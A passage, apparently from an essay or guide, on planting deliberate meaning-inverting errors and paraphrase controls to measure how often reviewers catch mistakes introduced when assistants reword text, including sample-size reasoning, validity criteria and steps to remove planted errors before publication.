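Planting more errors also gives a more precise estimate of how many a reviewer catches. If a reviewer finds 14 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from 48 to 85 percent. If the reviewer finds 70 out of 100, the range narrows to between 60 and 78 percent.

The test also needs accurate paraphrases as controls, to measure how often the reviewer rejects harmless changes. The paraphrases should change as much wording as real edits do and include awkward cases, such as "not safe" becoming "unsafe" or "the perks do not outweigh the cons" becoming "the cons outweigh the perks". Two people should confirm beforehand that each paraphrase keeps the meaning and that each planted error changes it.

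It is best to decide in advance what counts as a valid test. Kaliutau fixed all the texts before any judge saw them, and required each judge to accept at least 90 percent of the versions that differed only in their heading and at most 5 percent of those that denied the source. At least 95 percent of the passages also needed usable verdicts under both conditions. Only three of the eight comparisons met all these requirements, although the results of all eight were in the same direction.

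Reviewers should know that the organisation runs such tests, but not which documents contain planted errors or how many there are. The person who inserts the errors should not review those documents. Planted errors should also be rare, as natural ones are. But if one sentence in every 100 contains a planted error, a test of 100 errors needs 10,000 sentences, so an organisation may have to spread the test over months of ordinary work.

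Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. The person choosing them is likely to pick clear examples, and a changed word may clash with the rest of the passage. If a different model inserts the errors, its style may make them noticeable. When an assistant introduces an error while rewording a whole sentence, the error may fit in smoothly.

They could also be harder to find. Someone who changes one small word in an otherwise untouched sentence leaves few clues, whereas an assistant that misunderstands a sentence may also damage the wording or contradict the next line. The reversed reason in the self-driving-car essay, for instance, contradicted the essay's conclusion.

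An organisation can make its test more realistic by collecting real inversions from its samples and inserting similar ones in new documents. The planted errors will still differ somewhat from natural ones, because the collection will contain only errors that somebody noticed. Reviewers who catch 90 percent of the planted errors may therefore catch a smaller share of the natural ones.

Every planted error must be removed before anyone publishes or relies on the text. The safest method is to plant errors only in copies and log each one with the correct wording. If the test must use live documents, software should restore the logged wording after the review and block publication until it confirms that every planted error is gone. A second person should then check each logged passage in the final text, even where a reviewer caught the error, because the reviewer may have replaced it with a different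 mistake.
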